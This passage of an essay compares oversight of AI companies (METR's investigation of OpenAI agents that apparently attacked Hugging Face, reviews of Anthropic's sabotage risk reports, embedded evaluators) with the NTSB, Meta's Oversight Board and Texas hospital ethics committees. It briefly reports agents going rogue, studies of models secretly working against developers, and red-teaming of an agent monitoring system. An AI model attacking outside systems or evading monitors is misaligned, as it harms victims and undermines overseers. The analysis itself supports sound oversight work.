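METR replies that outsiders learned far more than they otherwise would have. OpenAI brought them in while its own inquiry was under way, shared raw reasoning that companies normally keep secret and was forthcoming when they asked for more. METR thinks this set an "excellent precedent". The published results partly support that view. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the investigators' report ran to 91 pages and OpenAI's to 37, and that the investigators corrected the common account of why the agents had attacked. OpenAI's report also left out the prompt its researchers had given the agents.

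Both sides have a point, because they are judging different things. The investigation was a good source on the models, but OpenAI's terms ensured that it was a poor one on the company. Those terms are also part of the precedent. Another developer could now give outsiders six days, forbid some subjects, reserve the right to redact, and point out that METR had praised a similar arrangement.

Hugging Face didn't need anyone's permission to publish. Forlini notes that the company's post-mortem, which came out four weeks before OpenAI's, included lines of code and evidence from its systems. But a victim can describe only its side of a break-in, and most victims, like the clinic with the leaked spreadsheet, don't employ people who could write such a report.

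### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Outsiders can also examine a company's argument that its models are safe. METR has done this several times for Anthropic, beginning in October 2025 with Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models. For the next such report, on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version. METR (2026) published reviews of both the February draft and a March revision, and described the changes between them.

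The reviewers have been willing to disagree. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the danger of models automating AI research. METR then reviewed a set of changes and said it expected Anthropic to include them in the public version. This exchange is better evidence of influence than a company's promise to listen. However, Opus 4.6 was already on sale, so the review could improve the argument for the release but could not delay the release.

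METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, one in October and the other in November. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarized METR's position that autumn: it questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. The August report described the situation as of July 15, so the November review appeared nearly four months after the date it concerned. At the current pace of development, a new model could replace the one under review in that time.

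Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an external review of the August report but had not done so when the report was published. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz thinks the Trust should at least ask for one next time. If the trustees chose the reviewers and received the results directly, the reviewers would have less reason to worry about annoying the managers whose argument they were checking.

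### Promises of employee-level access

In September 2026 both companies promised to go further by bringing in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company for an extended period. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed giving them much the same access as employees and the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month leading AI companies signed a one-page accord at the White House that included independent evaluation but did not specify how it should work.

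The details were harder to settle. Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that as late as October 5 both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. They worried that evaluators might take trade secrets to a rival. One proposal was to have employees watch the evaluators work, and another was to bar evaluators from working at two laboratories at once.

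Anthropic replied that Reuters' account did not describe all its discussions, and that evaluators already known to it controlled their own methods and conclusions. However, it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it redacted confidential information but did not seek the right to approve whole reports.

Companies have some reason to worry about sharing secrets with outside investigators. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026, though it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. But the details a company most wants to hide may be the ones that matter for safety. For example, the way a company trained a model is valuable to competitors and may also explain why the model misbehaves.

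Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, and Anthropic agreed to pay for the work. Accenture and Anthropic already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In an open letter that more than 200 researchers have signed, evaluators argue that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess. Faculty would not meet that standard because of its owner's business with Anthropic, however good its staff are.

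In October, Anthropic went further with METR, giving six of its researchers company laptops, office space and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The researchers can assess the company's models, incidents and practices. Anthropic gave up the right to block publication and may ask for removals only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

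These terms fix much of what was wrong with the investigation at OpenAI, but so far they apply to only one organisation. Groups on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and still need permission to publish. Those on the middle tier can publish without approval but see less than METR does.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to the permanent inspectors whom regulators place in large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs rejects the comparison because banks get whole teams of examiners and six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Bank examiners also have legal authority, whereas Anthropic could presumably withdraw METR's access.

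### What OpenAI's evaluators may examine

The agreements OpenAI signed with its four outside assessors on November 16 are narrower than Altman's pledge. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz approves of the choice of assessors but objects that their assignments are short, that they cannot read the company's internal Slack messages, and that OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. Three safety researchers whom the company had recently dismissed made similar criticisms.

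Each group has a narrow subject:

- Apollo will put six people inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. It had proposed a broader survey.
- Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and cannot share results about internal-only models with the public. A second assessment of about eight weeks may follow in early 2027.
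- Goodfire will study what happens inside the models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

These projects are worthwhile, and METR will set its own priorities within the run it examines. But Mowshowitz points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. For example, if managers released a model before the SAG finished its review, no evaluator would be responsible for finding out.

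Apollo's publication terms are fairly good. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but not a finding that is merely unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any removals weaken its case. Apollo has less freedom to publish what employees tell it. It can do so only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that a manager had waived a test, and there was no written record, OpenAI could keep the claim out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo could then disclose that OpenAI had declined, so readers would at least know that something was missing.

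A METR employee and a Redwood employee spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents, and METR reported in October that they had found several new vulnerabilities. A similar exercise at Anthropic in March also found several. Companies seem most comfortable with outsiders who look for flaws in software, perhaps because engineers can fix those flaws without anyone having to decide whether a manager was wrong.

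### Meta's Oversight Board

Unlike these evaluators, Meta's Oversight Board can make decisions that bind the company. Meta must follow its decisions on whether a particular post stays on Facebook or Instagram, unless doing so could break the law. Its recommendations on Meta's general policies are advisory, but Meta must respond to them publicly, normally within 60 days.

In January 2023 Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, threatened his political opponents with violence in a video on Facebook. Meta left it up as newsworthy. That June, Meta's Oversight Board overruled the decision and recommended suspending Hun Sen's accounts for at least six months. Meta removed the video, as the ruling required, but the recommendation was not binding, and Meta refused to suspend the accounts.

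By the Oversight Board's count, Meta had implemented about three-quarters of the board's more than 300 recommendations, at least in part, by the end of 2025. This is a respectable record, but the percentage counts a minor clarification of the rules the same as a change that would cost Meta money. The board may also avoid recommendations that it expects Meta to reject.

Meta can still make its largest decisions without the board. In January 2025 it ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful conduct. That April, the board complained that Meta had announced the changes hastily and departed from its usual procedure.

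Binding power does not guarantee access to information either. When the Oversight Board reviewed Donald Trump's suspension from Facebook in 2021, it asked the company 46 questions. The company refused to answer seven and answered two only partly. It declined to discuss, among other subjects, how its design choices might have contributed to the violence at the US Capitol. The board could order the company to restore an account but could not compel it to answer these questions.

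The board's independence is also expensive. In 2019 Meta put $130 million into the trust that funds the board, and it added $150 million in 2022. An AI company could afford a similar body but might be less willing to obey it, because a binding decision against a new model could cost the company billions, while restoring or deleting one post costs Meta almost nothing. The Oversight Board's approach is therefore better suited to decisions about single incidents, such as whether to switch off the bookkeeping agent's uploads, than to decisions about major releases.

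### The National Transportation Safety Board

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates airline accidents without needing an invitation from the airline. Federal law lets its investigators enter accident sites, inspect wreckage and records, and compel witnesses to testify. The agency has about 400 staff, decides which questions to investigate, and publishes its findings. A major investigation commonly takes a year or two.

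The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) needs the companies' knowledge, because the people who built a new aircraft understand it best. Under its party system, the NTSB invites organisations involved in an accident, such as the airline, the manufacturer and the pilots' union, to supply technical specialists. These specialists join working groups under NTSB investigators and help establish the facts. Lawyers and insurers cannot take part.

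Once the facts are gathered, NTSB staff analyze them without the companies. A party may submit its own view of the cause, but the board's members decide what caused the accident and vote on the final report. Boeing's engineers, for example, can correct factual errors but cannot edit findings that blame Boeing. METR's investigators similarly drew on company expertise by speaking to OpenAI's researchers and wrote their own conclusions, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report and comment on its tone.

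The NTSB can also discipline the companies. In 2024, while the NTSB was investigating how a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 in flight, Boeing gave journalists details that the agency had not released. The NTSB cut off Boeing's access to the information the investigation produced and barred it from questioning witnesses at the public hearing. At OpenAI, the company under investigation had the power to cut off access.

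Around 2000 the research organisation RAND, which studied the party system at the NTSB's request, warned that companies facing large lawsuits have a strong interest in how an investigation turns out. The NTSB often depends on these companies' specialists because it has too few of its own. The NTSB is legally independent, but the president nominates its board members, and in 2025 the Trump administration removed the vice chair, Alvin Brown, before his term had ended.

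An AI version of the NTSB would need to work faster. A type of aircraft may fly for decades, so a report after 18 months can still prevent crashes, but an AI model may be obsolete by then. Investigators could publish urgent findings early, as the NTSB already does, and take longer to determine the causes. They would also need to secure the evidence immediately. Even with a legal right to the records, they could not have recovered the agents' first message board, because OpenAI had erased it when it rebuilt Artifactory.

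## Deference to doctors in clinical ethics committees

Outsiders cannot count how often OpenAI's SAG sides with the engineers whose work it reviews, so hospitals offer better evidence on deference. Many have a clinical ethics committee that helps settle disputes over a patient's treatment, and researchers in Texas have counted how often such committees side with the doctor.

Clinical ethics committees spread in the United States after 1976, when the Supreme Court of New Jersey ruled in the case of Karen Ann Quinlan, a young woman in a persistent vegetative state whose father wanted doctors to remove her ventilator. According to *It's Worth What You Can Sell It for*, a survey of clinical ethicists' jobs and pay, the court directed hospitals to set up ethics committees to resolve such cases before they reached a judge. In 1992 a national accrediting body began to require hospitals to have a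 way to handle ethical conflicts. Larger hospitals usually meet this requirement with an ethics consultation service, in which one adviser, a small team or a whole committee reviews cases on request.

Disputes over medical futility best test whether committees defer to doctors. In these disputes, doctors believe that life support can no longer help a patient in intensive care and want to provide only comfort care, but the family wants treatment to continue. The patient is nearly always too ill to decide, so a relative or another surrogate decides instead. The hospital's committee must then weigh a colleague's opinion against that of a surrogate who usually has no medical training and whom the members may never have met.

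### Agreeing with a doctor and deferring to one

Suppose a doctor wants to take an 80-year-old man with failing lungs and kidneys off a ventilator, and his daughter objects. One committee reads the scans, gets a second opinion from a specialist on another ward, asks the daughter what her father used to say about such treatment, and then agrees with the doctor. Another committee agrees after noting that the doctor has run the unit for twenty years. Only the second committee has deferred, because it accepted the judgement based on who made it, though the two decisions may look identical in the hospital's records.

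Deference is sometimes reasonable. The doctor probably knows better than the committee whether the man's lungs will recover, and a committee that second-guessed every prognosis would make many mistakes of its own. But a doctor's training gives no special authority to judge whether three more weeks on a ventilator are worth having if he will never wake up, because that is not a medical question.

In *Procedural Due Process and Intramural Hospital Dispute Resolution Mechanisms*, the law professor Thaddeus Pope stresses that futility decisions depend heavily on such value judgements. Doctors, lawyers and ethicists spent years trying to define futile treatment, and by the mid-1990s many had given up and turned to procedure instead. Fair procedure matters a great deal because there is no agreed definition to check decisions against.

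### The Texas procedure

The Texas Advance Directives Act of 1999 gave hospital committees unusual power. If the committee agrees with the doctor, the hospital may eventually stop life support over the family's objections, and nobody involved need fear a lawsuit. Before the legislature changed the details in 2023, the procedure had six steps:

1. The attending physician, the doctor in charge of the patient's care, refuses the family's request to continue treatment and refers the case to an ethics or medical committee.
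2. The hospital gives the family at least 48 hours' notice of the meeting, a statement of their rights, and a state list of organisations that might accept the patient or help to arrange a transfer.
3. The committee meets. The family may attend, and the attending physician may not be a member.
4. The committee deliberates, usually in private, and gives the family a written explanation of its decision.
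5. If the committee agrees with the doctor, the hospital continues treatment for ten days while it tries to find another doctor or hospital willing to take over.
6. After ten days, the hospital may stop life support.

If the committee agrees with the family, the attending physician may still refuse to provide the treatment but must try to transfer the patient to a doctor who will provide it.

Transfers are hard to arrange. In December 2016 the state list contained three health care providers, four law firms and two advocacy groups. The hospital treating a baby named Sun Hudson contacted 40 others with newborn intensive care units, and none would accept him. A court could extend the ten days only if the family showed a reasonable expectation of finding a willing doctor or hospital in the extra time. On the usual reading of the Act, judges could not ask whether the committee had been right.

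In Texas, doctors, other staff and hospitals need only follow the procedure to be immune from civil and criminal liability and from discipline by licensing boards. Other states lack this guarantee. Pope (2011) told Texas legislators in *Written Testimony for a Hearing on H.B. 3520* that many of them protect doctors who refuse inappropriate treatment only if the decision meets accepted medical standards. Few doctors rely on those laws, because opinions about end-of-life care differ so much that a doctor can rarely be sure of meeting that test. The Texas procedure is optional, but a doctor who refuses treatment without following it loses the certainty of protection.

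Deference is more dangerous when a committee can give the doctor legal immunity. A Texas committee that defers grants this immunity without having tested the doctor's reasons, and the family has almost no other recourse. When a committee is only advisory, the doctor remains as answerable as before, and a court can still correct a bad decision.

### The 2023 amendments

The Texas Legislature amended the Act in 2023 after eight months of negotiations, and the main changes took effect that September. Texas Hospital Association's *End-of-Life Care in Texas Hospitals* describes the negotiations as the first in 20 years to include all the advocacy groups involved. Texas Catholic Conference of Bishops' *SUPPORT HB 3162* lists supporters including the state's hospital and medical associations, Texas Right to Life and the Coalition for Texans with Disabilities.

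| Rule | Before | Since September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of the meeting | 48 hours | Seven days |
| Time to find a transfer | 10 days | 25 days, starting later if doctors first perform a procedure that makes a transfer more likely |
| Grounds for the decision | None listed | Five factors, and no judgement of the patient's quality of life |
| Private deliberation | Usual practice | Neither the treating staff nor the family may attend |
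| Written decision | An explanation | The committee's reasoning, the patient's main conditions and the facilities contacted about a transfer |
| Court review | Extra time only, if a transfer is reasonably likely | Unchanged |
| Committee membership | The attending physician may not be a member | Unchanged |

Several of these changes make deference harder. A committee that must explain its decision cannot easily give trust in the doctor as its reason. The treating staff must leave before deliberations begin, so members no longer have to contradict a colleague who is in the room.

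The five factors help less than they might. One is whether the treatment is consistent with the prevailing standard of care, so the committee still relies on what doctors generally do, though this is better than relying on one doctor's opinion. Another is whether the treatment will cause severe pain that its benefits do not outweigh. Doctors can assess the pain, but somebody still has to decide how much a few more weeks of life are worth, even though the law forbids judging quality of life. A hospital may still fill the committee entirely with its own doctors.

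### How often Texas committees agreed with doctors

The main evidence comes from a survey that researchers at a university cancer center mailed to 409 member hospitals of the Texas Hospital Association in 2004. Of these, 197 (48%) sent usable replies, and 58 of those hospitals had used the procedure for particular patients. Only 46 said how many times, and the researchers discarded six of those replies as inconsistent. The remaining 40 hospitals had reviewed 256 cases since 1999, and their committees agreed with the doctors in 178 (70%).

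That figure is weak even as a count, because more than half the hospitals did not send a usable reply and the rest were describing their own conduct. The other 78 cases were not necessarily disagreements, since some disputes end during the review when the patient dies or the family changes its mind. If a third of those never reached a decision, the committees would have agreed with doctors in 77% of the cases they decided.

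Hospitals did not always use the power that the committees gave them. Pope's summary of the survey reports that 78 patients died before the waiting period ended, the families of 71 agreed to stop treatment, hospitals transferred 30, and eight improved enough for doctors to reconsider. Another 78 were still alive when the waiting period ended. Hospitals stopped treatment for 33 of them and continued it for 45 despite the committees' decisions. (These numbers add up to 265, so some patients presumably appear twice.)

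Earlier figures come from Baylor University Medical Center in Dallas. *Resolution of futility by due process* (2003), by Robert Fine and Thomas Mayo, two of the law's main authors, described the first experience with the Act. In the year before the Act, according to Pope, Baylor had 14 futility cases. Two patients died during the consultations, and the other 12 families agreed to stop treatment, one after about a month. In the first 16 months under the Act there were 36 cases, and in 29 of them the family agreed promptly. Only five went through the formal procedure. Three of those five families agreed after reading the committee's report, and the other two patients died during the waiting period. The committee presumably sided with the doctors all five times, but five cases are too few to conclude much.

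The number of futility cases at Baylor nearly doubled, from 1.2 to 2.3 a month. Doctors may have raised more disputes because they now had a way to win them, though publicity around a new law could also have led staff to ask for help more often.

Other hospitals report even higher agreement rates. At Memorial Hermann in Houston, the committee agreed with the doctor in 30 of 34 cases (88%) between 2000 and 2013. Massachusetts General Hospital, which is outside the Texas system, reported 75%.

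Committees see only a small and unusual share of disputes. Sixteen large Texas hospitals reported 974 futility cases over periods of two to five years, but they used the formal procedure in 65 and stopped treatment in 27. Doctors mostly choose which cases go forward. If they refer only the patients about whom they are most certain, a careful committee will usually agree with them, so a high agreement rate could reflect doctors' caution in choosing cases.

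The procedure has since become even rarer. In the hospital association's 2012 survey, 202 hospitals reported 30 uses in about six years, and in a later study 94 hospitals reported four uses in two years. The 2023 amendments required hospitals to report each case to the state. Texas Health and Human Services' *Medical Ethics Committee Reporting* (2025) records no reports between September and December 2023, but this is little evidence of how often hospitals used the procedure, because they had 180 days to report each case. Pope later wrote in Medical Futility Blog's *Texas Advance Directives Act* (2026) that the state's reports still showed almost no use.

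Pope offers four possible explanations. Hospitals may be settling more disputes informally, or failing to report cases. Doctors may be giving in to families because the procedure is cumbersome and brings bad publicity. Or families may be giving in because they expect the committee to back the doctor. If so, a committee's reputation for deference would affect patients whose cases it never heard, and agreement rates would not include those cases.

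The new reports will not update the 70% figure, because hospitals do not have to tell the state whether the committee agreed with the doctor. They must report whether the committee met and what happened to the patient.

### Two ways to reach 70%

Even a perfect count could not show whether committees defer. Assume that every case has a right answer, and that a committee sometimes copies the doctor and otherwise judges for itself. Let *q* be the share of referred cases in which the doctor is right, *a* the committee's accuracy when it judges for itself, and *d* the share of cases in which it copies the doctor. The agreement rate is:

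d + (1 − d) × [qa + (1 − q)(1 − a)]

Inside the square brackets, *qa* covers the cases in which the doctor and the committee are both right, and (1 − *q*)(1 − *a*) covers those in which both are wrong. An agreement rate gives one equation with three unknowns, so very different committees can have the same rate.

A committee that never copies doctors can agree with them as often as one that sometimes does. If doctors are right in 90% of cases and a committee that never copies them is 75% accurate, the agreement rate is 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25, or 70%. At another hospital, where doctors are right in only 60% of cases, a committee copies the doctor a third of the time and is 75% accurate when it judges for itself. It agrees with the doctors in 55% of the cases it judges for itself, so its overall agreement rate is ⅓ + ⅔ × 0.55, which is also 70%.

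| Out of 100 cases | Committee that never copies | Committee that copies a third of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor is right | 90 | 60 |
| Committee agrees with doctor | 70 | 70 |
| Committee agrees with a doctor who is wrong | 2.5 | 20 |
| Committee overrules a doctor who is right | 22.5 | 10 |
| Committee reaches the right answer | 75 | 70 |

Of the 178 agreements in the Texas survey, about six would be mistaken endorsements under the first set of assumptions and about 51 under the second.

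In the table, the independent committee is right in 75 cases out of 100 and the doctors it reviews are right in 90, so the hospital would make fewer mistakes if the committee deferred to them. But the mistakes are not equally bad. If the hospital stops treatment only when doctor and committee agree, wrongful withdrawals fall from ten to 2.5, while 22.5 patients stay on life support that a doctor was right to want to end. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much those patients suffer, how scarce the beds are, and how much worse it is to end a life wrongly than to prolong treatment wrongly.

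Better data could show whether committees agree with doctors because they defer to them or because the doctors are right. The most direct test of deference would give committees matched case files, some recommending that treatment stop, some that it continue, and some making no recommendation. If decisions followed the recommendation when the medical facts were the same, the committees would be deferring. An outside panel could also review real files without knowing what the doctor or the committee had decided, which would give some idea of how often the doctors were right. Members could record a private opinion before hearing the doctor's, so that researchers could see who changed sides and why.

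Knowing which side wanted to stop treatment would help show whether committees defer to doctors, too. Texas committees also review cases in which the family wants to stop treatment and the doctor refuses. A committee that backed doctors as often in those cases as in cases where the doctor wanted to stop would look more deferential, though the doctors might have been right in both kinds of case.

Patient outcomes provide limited evidence about whether these decisions were right. A patient whose treatment stops usually dies whether or not the prognosis was correct, so mistakes come to light mainly when treatment continues. Tinslee Lewis, born in 2019 with a congenital heart defect, spent years on a ventilator at Cook Children's Medical Center in Fort Worth. Her doctors considered further treatment futile and harmful, and the committee agreed. Her mother went to court, treatment continued, and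 in April 2022 Tinslee went home with a portable ventilator. Her recovery is evidence against the committee's decision, but it does not settle whether so long in intensive care was right for her, and an error rate cannot be estimated from one famous case.

### Pope's objections and the defenders' replies

Pope argues that the procedure for stopping treatment without consent is unfair, not that hospitals should never do this. He objects mainly that it has no neutral decision-maker, because the committee belongs to the hospital whose doctor it is judging. In the 2004 survey, 56% of hospitals had a medical review committee separate from their ethics committee. Half of these review committees had five members or fewer, and most had only doctors and administrators. Pope told legislators in 2011 that fewer than 10% of Texas ethics committees had a community member.

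A doctor chairs Memorial Hermann's committee, which also includes three doctors chosen by the chief medical officer and three nurses chosen by the chief nursing officer. Robert Truog, a Harvard professor who has criticised the law for years, warns that such committees may become a rubber stamp, especially when families hold unpopular beliefs.

Members may also know that a long stay in intensive care costs the hospital money. At one major Houston hospital, at least seven patients whose treatment ended under the Act had no public or private insurance. That number does not establish bias without figures on how many uninsured patients the hospital treated and how ill they were, but a neutral committee would not raise the suspicion.

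Written decisions varied just as widely in quality before the amendments. In the case of Emilio Gonzales, a child, Seton hospital in Austin wrote two careful reports setting out the facts and its reasoning. In the case of Maurice Davis, Memorial Hermann used a printed form with spaces for the background, the treatment under review and the conclusion, but none for reasons. Neither families nor researchers could tell from such a form whether the committee had tested the doctor's opinion.

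Pope's last main objection is the lack of an appeal. He wants courts to check whether the hospital followed fair procedures and had substantial evidence, but not to decide medical questions afresh, because judges lack the expertise and patients often die before a hearing. Under American law, roughly this test already applies when hospitals discipline their doctors, so in Pope's view hospitals need only give patients the same protections they give those doctors.

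Defenders reply that critics are comparing the committee with an ideal court. The Texas Medical Association quotes Stuart Pickell, a doctor who has worked with several committees, as saying that before committees existed "the doctor would just decide". On this view, even an imperfect committee is progress because it gives more people time to question a controversial decision. Pickell adds that most committees include doctors, social workers, chaplains and other professionals. That may be true of ethics committees, but the law also lets hospitals use the narrower medical committees that the survey described. Most of the people on Pickell's list also work for the hospital.

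Pickell and Pope disagree about what the committees replaced. If doctors used to decide alone, a committee that sometimes says no has reduced their power. Pope thinks doctors who cannot persuade a family usually give in, for fear of being sued. If so, the Act increased doctors' power, because they had rarely dared to overrule families before. The Baylor figures fit Pope's account slightly better, since the hospital apparently overruled no family in the year before the Act. But Baylor is a single hospital with a strong ethics service and may not have been typical.

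Mayo, who served on five hospital ethics committees over 15 years, argues in the lecture *Medical futility in Texas* that most criticisms of the Texas law come from myths and misunderstandings. According to *Texas act formalizes ethics committee role in disputes*, he and Fine think the law aims for a collaborative process rather than an adversarial one. Yet both have accepted that it could be better, and Fine defends it essentially by arguing that every alternative is worse.

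A hospital's refusal to accept a transfer is poor evidence about the medicine, because hospitals also refuse patients who cannot pay or whose families have just been through a bitter dispute. This weakens another defence, that the search for a transfer provides an outside check because the committee may be right if dozens of hospitals refuse the patient.

The courts have not settled the argument. In 2015, Houston Methodist Hospital's committee sided with David Christopher Dunn's doctors, who wanted to stop treating him. His father agreed, but his mother did not. The hospital kept treating him under a court order until he died. In 2019 an appeals court dismissed his mother's challenge to the law, reasoning that the hospital had never deprived him of anything. The medical association welcomed the ruling, but the court had not decided whether the committee was a fair judge. A different appeals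 court later found that the procedure had not given Tinslee Lewis's mother due process.

### What ethics consultation changes

Most ethics consultants lack the power of a Texas committee. They talk to the doctors and the family, set out the medical facts and the patient's values, and try to find something everyone can accept. Lawrence Schneiderman and colleagues tested this kind of help in a randomised trial, published in 2003, with 551 adults in intensive care at seven American hospitals. Each patient's treatment had led, or seemed about to lead, to a conflict over values. Some patients received an ethics consultation and the others usual care.

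*Benefits of Ethics Consultation When Life-Sustaining Treatments are Unlikely to be Beneficial* (Nanavaty) reports that, among patients who died before leaving hospital, those who had an ethics consultation spent 8.7 days there, compared with 11.6 for those who did not. They also spent 1.4 fewer days in intensive care and 1.7 fewer on a ventilator. Consultation did not affect how many patients died. *Ethics consultations reduce time and procedures in intensive care* (2004) reports that at least 80% of the relatives, patients and staff interviewed found consultation helpful, and that surrogates did not feel the consultant had pressured them.

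These results are encouraging, but they don't show whether the consultants deferred to doctors. Treatment would be shorter whether a consultant helped a family understand a hopeless prognosis or politely wore them down on the doctor's behalf. The unchanged death rate makes serious harm less likely, although a trial of this size could miss a small effect. The researchers also treated extra days of life support as probably useless if the patient died anyway, but a daughter might want those three days to say goodbye.

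In *Medical Disputes and Conflicting Values* (2020), the law professor Janet Dolgin concludes that ethics consultation generally handles futility disputes better than statutes or courts do, with court review available if consultation fails. The trial gives some support to her conclusion about consultation. The option of court review is just as important, because families may bargain on more equal terms when the hospital cannot be certain of winning.

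National surveys suggest that ethics consultants have much in common with the people they advise. In a survey from around 2000, summarised in *Clinical Ethics Support for Healthcare Personnel* (Rasoal, Skovdahl and colleagues, 2017), 34% of those performing consultations were doctors, 31% were nurses, 11% were social workers and 10% were chaplains. Only 41% had formal, supervised training in ethics consultation. Shared training helps a consultant spot a weak prognosis, but it may also make a colleague's assumptions about a good death seem obviously right.

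Ellen Fox and colleagues later repeated the survey with a sample of 600 hospitals. In *Ethics Consultation in U.S. Hospitals* (2022), they estimated that the number of consultations had risen by 94% since 2000, to 68,000 a year. But the median hospital still handled only three a year. Large hospitals had far more, so a consultant there can build up experience. Someone who sees three cases a year, perhaps only one of them about futility, will find it much harder to tell a specialist that the prognosis looks wrong.

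### Committees that only advise

Norway's clinical ethics committees are purely advisory. A doctor can bring them a dispute over life support, but the doctor responsible for the patient still makes the decision and remains answerable for it. In Canada, most of the 105 hospitals with committees in one survey described the committees' role as mainly advisory, according to Rasoal and colleagues.

An advisory committee can still defer to doctors. Its members may find it easier to disagree than Texan members do, since the decision stays with their colleague, but there seem to be no figures that would test this. The clearer advantage comes after a mistake, when a Norwegian doctor who stopped treatment with a committee's support may still have to justify the decision to the authorities. The committee's agreement is a weak justification if the committee never asked for the doctor's reasons.

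## Evidence from other review bodies

A hospital ethics committee's decision is hard to check because no other committee decides the same case. Researchers have been able to compare how different committees that approve animal experiments decide the same case. Studies of psychiatric tribunals, drug advisers and airline safety committees cover other parts of a board's design, such as the power to make binding decisions and protection for people who report mistakes.

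### Animal research committees

In 1985 the US government began requiring institutions that use animals in federally funded research to have an animal care and use committee. A scientist submits a plan for an experiment, called a protocol, and the committee votes on whether to approve it.

Plous and Herzog (2001), in *Reliability of protocol reviews for animal research*, tested how consistently committees decide on animal research protocols. Each of 50 randomly sampled committees submitted three animal behaviour protocols it had recently reviewed, and another committee in the sample reviewed each protocol again. The two sets of decisions were statistically unrelated. When one committee rejected a protocol, the other usually approved it. *The institutional review board is an impediment to human research*, a commentary that quotes the study, adds that agreement was no better than chance even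 for painful or fatal procedures.

Committees also rated their own institutions' protocols much more highly than outside reviewers did, and had approved 98% of them, according to *Analysis of Animal Research Ethics Committee Membership at American Institutions* (Hansen, Goodman and Chandna, 2012). Yet reviewers judged 61% of the 150 protocols to be hard to understand, poorly designed or unconvincing about the type and number of animals.

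The result about approval decisions may be weaker than it looks. If the 98% figure applies to these 150 protocols, the home committees had rejected only about three of them, which is too few to reveal a relationship. The gap in quality ratings does not depend on those few rejections, but it could arise without bias, because a home committee may know the laboratory and have had a chance to question the scientist.

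Independence would not correct members' unreliable judgement. Suppose each member of the five-member board in the earlier example objected to 30% of releases, whether dangerous or safe. Even if the members voted independently, a majority vote would stop 16% of each kind.

Hansen and colleagues obtained these committees' membership lists for 21 of the 25 institutions that received the most money from the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research. On average, 67% of members did animal research, 15% were vets, 10% had no tie to the institution, and 8% were non-scientists affiliated with it. Animal researchers made up 93% of the chairs. On a typical committee, they could outvote all the other members, and they had a reason to be lenient with colleagues who would later vote on their protocols.

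The study did not test whether committees with more researchers approved more protocols. It was also partly the work of People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals, which campaigns against animal experiments. That affiliation matters less for the membership counts, which come from official records, than for the conclusion that such committees are probably biased.

There is some direct evidence that committees defer to applicants. *How animal ethics committees make decisions*, a 2025 review of earlier research, found that members in some cases took an applicant's credentials or success in winning funds as a sign that a study was good and examined it less critically, according to Faunalytics' summary, *How Ethics Committees Review Animal Research*. Committees were also less likely to discuss whether an experiment was scientifically valid, which several countries, including the United States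 and Canada, do not require them to assess.

The review covered only 12 studies. Many were by the same researchers, and many relied on members' accounts of their own behaviour. *Critical Analysis of Assessment Studies of the Animal Ethics Review Process* had already reported in 2013 that very few studies evaluated how these committees work.

### Mental health tribunals

In the United Kingdom, a patient detained in a psychiatric hospital can ask a tribunal for release. *Predictors of Mental Health Review Tribunal (MHRT) outcome in a forensic inpatient* explains that the panel usually consists of a judge, a doctor and a lay member, and that it can order a discharge. Its decisions are binding, but it relies on the treating doctors for much of its evidence. They may have observed the patient for months, while the panel might spend an afternoon on the case. The doctor on the panel can at least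 question their reasoning. Most other European countries leave such reviews to a judge.

South Korea recently introduced a similar safeguard for involuntary psychiatric admissions, which previously had no formal review during the first six months. A new law set up independent committees at five national mental hospitals to review each case after about a month. From July 2018 to June 2019, 573 of 36,096 cases (1.6%) ended in discharge, according to *A Review of the Admission System for Mental Disorders in South Korea*.

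If the committees upheld all the other admissions, they agreed with the doctors 98.4% of the time. Under the formula applied to the Texas committees, a committee that never copied doctors could agree with them that often only if the doctors and the committee were each right in at least 98.4% of cases. Few people are that accurate on a question as uncertain as whether a psychiatric patient needs to be in hospital.

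Copying is one possible explanation. Another is that the committees ordered discharge only when somebody had clearly broken the rules. They would then have made most of their mistakes in one direction, which the formula does not allow for. The most common reason for discharge, at 19.2%, was illegal coercion, such as assault, in bringing the patient to hospital. A reviewer can establish such coercion without disputing a diagnosis.

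The committees also handled about 3,000 cases a month, or 600 for each of the five hospitals. Even if each hospital ran several panels, they probably had little time to question doctors closely. The low discharge rate could still understate the committees' influence, since a hospital that expects a review may avoid doubtful admissions.

In Israel, both treating psychiatrists and district psychiatric committees can discharge patients. Each committee has a lawyer as chair and two psychiatrists. *Balancing autonomy and beneficence at the time of psychiatric discharge* describes a national registry study in which Argo and colleagues found that patients discharged by the committees were more likely to return to hospital than those discharged by treating psychiatrists. Argo and colleagues suggested that the committees discharge patients because they mistakenly believe patients do better in the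 community.

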